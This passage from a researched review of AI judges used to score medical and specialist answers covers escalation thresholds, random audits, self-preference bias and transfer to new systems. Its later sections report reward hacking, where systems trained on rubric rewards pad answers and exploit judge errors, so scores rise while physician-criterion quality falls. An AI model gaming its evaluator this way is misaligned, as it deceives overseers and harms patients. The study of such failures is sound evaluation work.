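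A simpler safeguard, which Zrnic and Candès use, is to average each answer's chance of selection with its chance in a random sample. If experts can score 10% of answers and the two chances are weighted equally, no answer's chance falls below 5%, and no correction gets a weight above 20. A developer who has never checked a judge's confidence against expert labels should at least do this.

### Choosing between systems

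If a hospital only needs to know which of several systems is best, scoring questions that they all answer the same way doesn't help, even if the answer is wrong. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends experts the questions on which the leading candidates' answers differ most. After each label, it updates the probability that each system is the best and chooses the next question.

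On 23 datasets, the method needed fewer labels than any alternative tested, by up to 81.8%. Automatic measures compared the systems' answers with reference answers, so the results apply most directly to a hospital whose experts write a reference answer for each chosen question. The labels would also give a poor estimate of the winning system's pass rate, because if every system recommends the same dangerous dose, the method has no basis for sending that answer to an expert.

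### Escalating the unsure cases

Once a judge is in use, a developer can let it decide the cases on which it is confident and pass the rest to an expert. The confidence threshold determines how many errors get through. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold using human labels on a few hundred cases. They start with a very high threshold, so the judge decides only the cases on which it is most confident, and count how often its verdicts differ from the human labels. From that count they calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate they will accept.

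The number of labels this takes depends on how much disagreement with experts is acceptable. If a judge matches experts on all of 22 confident cases, a developer can be 90% sure that it disagrees with them on less than 10% of such cases. With two disagreements, the developer needs 52 cases. Showing with the same certainty that the rate is below 1% takes 230 confident cases with no disagreements. A small project can therefore set a threshold more easily for tone or completeness than for dangerous advice, which needs a stricter limit.

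Jung and colleagues used about 400 to 500 labels and judges that are now old, the strongest being GPT-4 Turbo. In their study, unsure cases went to a stronger model and then stayed unscored if that model was unsure too. The table shows the results for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people:

| Method | Cases decided | Share of 1,000 runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
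| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo decides when its own confidence is at least 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Three judges with thresholds set from people's labels | 56% | 91% |

The second row shows that a judge's own confidence is a poor basis for a threshold. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, and asking it to state its confidence in words or numbers was no better. Jung and colleagues imitated several annotators by running the judge five times, each time with five examples labelled by a different person, and averaging the results. This reduced the gap to less than 10 points, but a wrong verdict still had about a 28% chance of getting higher confidence than a right one.

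With 1,000 summaries a week, sending the undecided cases to an expert would mean about 443 to score, which would take 37 hours at five minutes each. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, people agreed less with one another on the undecided cases (82%) than on the decided ones (90%). A single expert's verdict on an undecided case may therefore be a matter of opinion, and the most serious cases may need two experts.

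### Confident errors and random audits

Even when the 90% target is met, people may disagree with one in ten of the verdicts the judge makes alone. The target also counts a misjudged tone and a missed overdose equally. Escalation doesn't catch errors the judge makes with confidence. Escalating disagreements between judges would also have missed the Polish exam answers that all seven wrongly passed.

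The remedy is to have experts score a fixed share of the verdicts that the judge was sure about. These have to be chosen at random, because any rule based on the judge's confidence would miss the same errors. Hiding the judge's verdict from the experts is also better, so that it doesn't sway them.

The audit also lets the developer estimate the system's quality with Zrnic and Candès's formula. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 answers in a month. It escalates 200, and experts pass 110 of them. It decides the other 800 itself and passes 700. Experts audit a random 80 of the 800 and find six wrong passes and two wrong fails. Each audited answer stands for ten, so the estimate is

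110 + 700 − (6 × 10) + (2 × 10) = 770 passes, or 77%

with a margin of error of about five points. Without the audit, the developer would have reported 81% and would not have known that the judge had probably passed about 60 bad answers.

The experts' comments on the six wrong passes matter as much as the estimate. If several of those passes share a mistake, the developer can add a criterion for it to the rubric or escalate every answer on that topic. But an audit of 80 verdicts has a 45% chance of containing no example of an error that affects one verdict in 100. Topics where a mistake could kill, such as drug interactions, need a higher audit rate. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer records each answer's chance of selection and divides its audited result by that chance.

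## Does a judge stay accurate on new systems, and when systems are trained to please it?

Developers measure a judge's agreement with experts on a particular set of questions and answers. That agreement may not hold if they apply the judge to a new AI system, task or institution, alter the inputs, or train a system on the judge's scores. Training is the most dangerous change because the system can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

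### New systems from the judge's own family

A judge can stay accurate on new systems. The trained judge in *ClinConsensus*, for example, agreed well with physicians on 11 models that were new to it. The best-studied risk is that a judge will favour answers from its own model family.

This has two likely causes. A model assigns higher probability to text like its own, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking this familiarity to biased ratings. A judge may also share the system's misconceptions and so accept an error it would have made itself. Either can happen even if the judge cannot identify which model wrote the answer.

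In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Hiding the names did not reduce this bias. On a sample of 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the rubric also made little difference.

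A judge's preference for its own replies can change how systems rank on safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* deleted half of the user's last message and checked whether each system's reply was overconfident. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while judges from three other companies put the figure at 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 from second to third place among four systems. GPT-5.5 was lenient with every system, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 16 percentage points to about 10. A gap of that size could be chance in a sample of 50 replies, although self-preference across all four judges was statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found, after a similar adjustment, that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family.

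Other studies found little or no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for real differences in quality and found no significant self-preference in any of three model families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), however, found self-preference in five of six judges. It also cites a study in which the bias depended on the subject, with Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favouring its own programming answers but not its medical ones.

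A judge can overrate its own answers and still put them below a rival's. The two Qwen models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this, ranking their own answers near the bottom but higher than the other judges did. D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) concluded in *YESciEval* that none of their four judges favoured itself, because all four gave Qwen's scientific answers the highest scores. Those scores don't rule out that some of the judges overrated their own answers.

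The null result in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* is good evidence about the judges it tested because it uses human scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares judges only with one another, and its physician review is unfinished, so it can't show which judge's ranking was right. But in Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers contradicted the physicians' ranking. Self-preference is therefore a problem for some judges, and using a judge from another model family is a simple precaution.

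### New questions and institutions

Early research suggested that fine-tuned judges transfer badly. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argued that training on one task with a fixed prompt turns a judge into a classifier for that task. Classifiers trained on the same data did about as well as judges that wrote out their verdicts, even when the classifier was built on DeBERTa, a much smaller model. This suggests that the judges had learned patterns in the training data rather than a general skill, although similar performance on familiar data doesn't prove it.

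*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested transfer more directly by comparing how judges did on new responses to questions from their training data and on responses to unfamiliar questions. The same models wrote the responses in both cases. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unfamiliar questions, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually led to the smallest drop.

Training a model as a judge does not have to damage its other abilities. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained as a judge did about as well as Qwen's general-purpose version on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. But those tests measure how well a model answers questions, and a model that answers well can still apply an unfamiliar rubric badly.

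A hospital that reuses a fixed benchmark can therefore benefit from training its judge on the benchmark's questions. If it wants to judge replies to new patients, it should test the judge on questions left out of training. None of these studies tested a judge at a new institution, where the patients, the rubric and the experts' strictness might all differ. A hospital that adopts another's judge should have its own experts score a sample of replies before relying on the published agreement rate.

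### Altered and damaged inputs

Altering a text in a known way can reveal whether a judge reads it closely. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 check whether a simulated patient described its medical history correctly. Almost every description was correct, so the team made the test harder by replacing 292 of 1,786 medical concepts with similar but wrong ones, such as "prediabetes" for diabetes.

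| Concepts | Kappa, judge and annotators | Kappa between the two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,786 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| The 292 altered ones | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The fall from 0.78 to 0.24 is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the first figure includes the altered concepts. The annotators, a nurse and a psychology graduate, also agreed much less with each other on those concepts. Kappa is low partly because most of the altered concepts were labelled inaccurate, and the published F1 scores imply that the judge and the annotators gave the same label to nearly four in five of them. The result is better evidence that subtle substitutions are hard to detect than that this judge is unusually fragile.

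A judge can agree with experts much less on some types of altered case than on others. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), a judge and three medical annotators scored AI responses to altered cancer cases. Kappa between the judge and the annotators' majority was 0.67 for one type of alteration and 0.07 for another, though each figure rests on fewer than 50 responses. The average scores for the second type were still close, at 0.30 from the judge and 0.33 from the annotators, so the judge's average was much more reliable than its individual verdicts. The annotators also found 37 of the 100 altered cases medically incoherent, so an expert should ideally check such cases before they are used to test a judge.

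D'Souza and colleagues damaged scientific answers much more obviously. Each answer summarized several research abstracts, and judges scored it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. For correctness, they added either sentences from a related summary (the subtle version) or unrelated sports news (the severe version). Llama 3.1 8B still scored answers containing sports news above 4 out of 5 for correctness.

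Fine-tuning on scores for undamaged answers made Llama even more generous, and further training on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. Training on a mixture worked best. The judge then gave about 1 to severely damaged answers, 3 to subtly damaged ones, and fairly high scores to undamaged ones. However, the training targets were 1 for severe damage and at most 3 for subtle damage, and the test answers were damaged in the same ways as the training answers. As with MedVAL, the judge may only have learned to recognize those kinds of damage, and here there were no expert scores to check this against.

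### How rubrics became rewards

Reinforcement learning improves a system by having it write several answers, scoring them, and making answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer. Specialist writing has no such check, so developers have started using a judge with a rubric to score answers.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A language model extracts a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of papers. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model then judges the plans, and the reward is the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

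Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. But they found the original model's plans more feasible in 64% of comparisons. Three newer judges also compared the plans, with varying success at matching the experts' majority:

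| Judge | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69% | 0.30 |

The choice of judge mattered even more for medical research plans. GPT-5 chose the trained model's plans 61% of the time, Gemini 69%, and Claude only 29%. No expert assessed these plans, so the results don't establish whether the medical training helped.

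### How a small error grows

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers but still be a poor source of rewards. Suppose a judge scores any answer that recommends "further tests" two points too high, and 1% of a system's answers do so. The average error is only 0.02 points, and a sample of 100 expert-labeled answers would probably include at most one such answer.

Now suppose the system writes eight answers to each question and learns to imitate the one with the highest score. If the two extra points always decide the winner, the phrase spreads quickly:

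| Round of training | Answers with the phrase | Judge's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.02 points |
| 1 | 8% | 0.15 points |
| 2 | 47% | 0.95 points |
| 3 | 99% | 1.99 points |

The judge's average error is now about 100 times larger because the system's answers have changed, though the judge has not. Real training is more gradual, and genuine improvements also earn points. The risk is greatest when exploiting a mistake in the judge or the rubric is easier than improving the answer.

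Goel and colleagues observed this during training. The frozen Qwen judge's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in the reward. The later plans also contained more superfluous detail. The team therefore used the model from step 100. Claude's scores for efficiency in cost and effort had also fallen, while the Qwen judge's had risen. The experts' doubts about feasibility suggest that Claude's efficiency scores were right, even though its overall preferences barely matched the experts'.

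### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows how far scores and quality can diverge. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, adding up the points for each criterion as HealthBench does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not supplied the rewards, then scored the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each case, like the training rubrics, and the other contained criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training.

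| Reward used in training | Case-specific criteria | Held-out physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that cancel the credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The usual score rose by more than five points while the score on the physicians' criteria fell by more than half. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9.

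The trained model answered the test message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text. Adding up points encourages this because several easy points can make up for missing the most important one. In edits to the original model's answers, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

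Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, but even the best version stayed far below the original model on the physicians' criteria. The training judge was part of the problem. A judge from the same model family passed answers that DeepSeek failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterward.

Other medical experiments had similar results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), scoring each criterion as met or not met produced higher rewards than a three-way scale, but a lower average score on medical tests (49.3 versus 51.5).

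This evidence has a serious gap because the second score in these medical experiments came from another AI judge. Goel and colleagues used experts, but only after training had finished. None of the experiments tracked judge and expert scores together during training, so it is unclear when a clinician, lawyer or scientist would have noticed the answers getting worse. Although the exact size of the fall on the physicians' criteria depends on DeepSeek's errors, the fall is too large to dismiss, particularly as judges from two companies also preferred the original model's answers when they had no rubric.

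### Checking a judge again

Whenever a developer adopts a new system or finishes training one, experts need to score a fresh random sample of its answers, because the old labels only show the judge's errors on the old system. With 50 new labels, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a sample this size can reveal a large drop in agreement but not a small one. The experts should also rescore a few of the old system's answers, mixed in with the new ones, to check whether their standards have changed.

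The judge has to stay fixed too. A developer should record its exact version, prompt and settings, because a provider's update can change its verdicts. Rerunning the judge on stored answers that experts have already scored will detect such a change. If its verdicts on those answers have not changed but it disagrees more with experts on new answers, the likely cause is the new system or its inputs.

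During training, a second judge can give early warning if its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family score the system every 20 steps. A constant bias, such as always scoring half a point too high, can't explain scores moving in opposite directions, because it shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. The second judge can still be wrong, and both may miss the same error.

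The final test should use a judge that had no role in training the system or in choosing which version to keep. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide when to stop training, then included it in the panel that scored the finished models, so the panel was not fully independent. Their expert comparison was a more independent test because the experts had not influenced any earlier choice. Besides the random sample, experts should read some of the answers that the training judge scored highest, since those are the most likely to have benefited from its mistakes.
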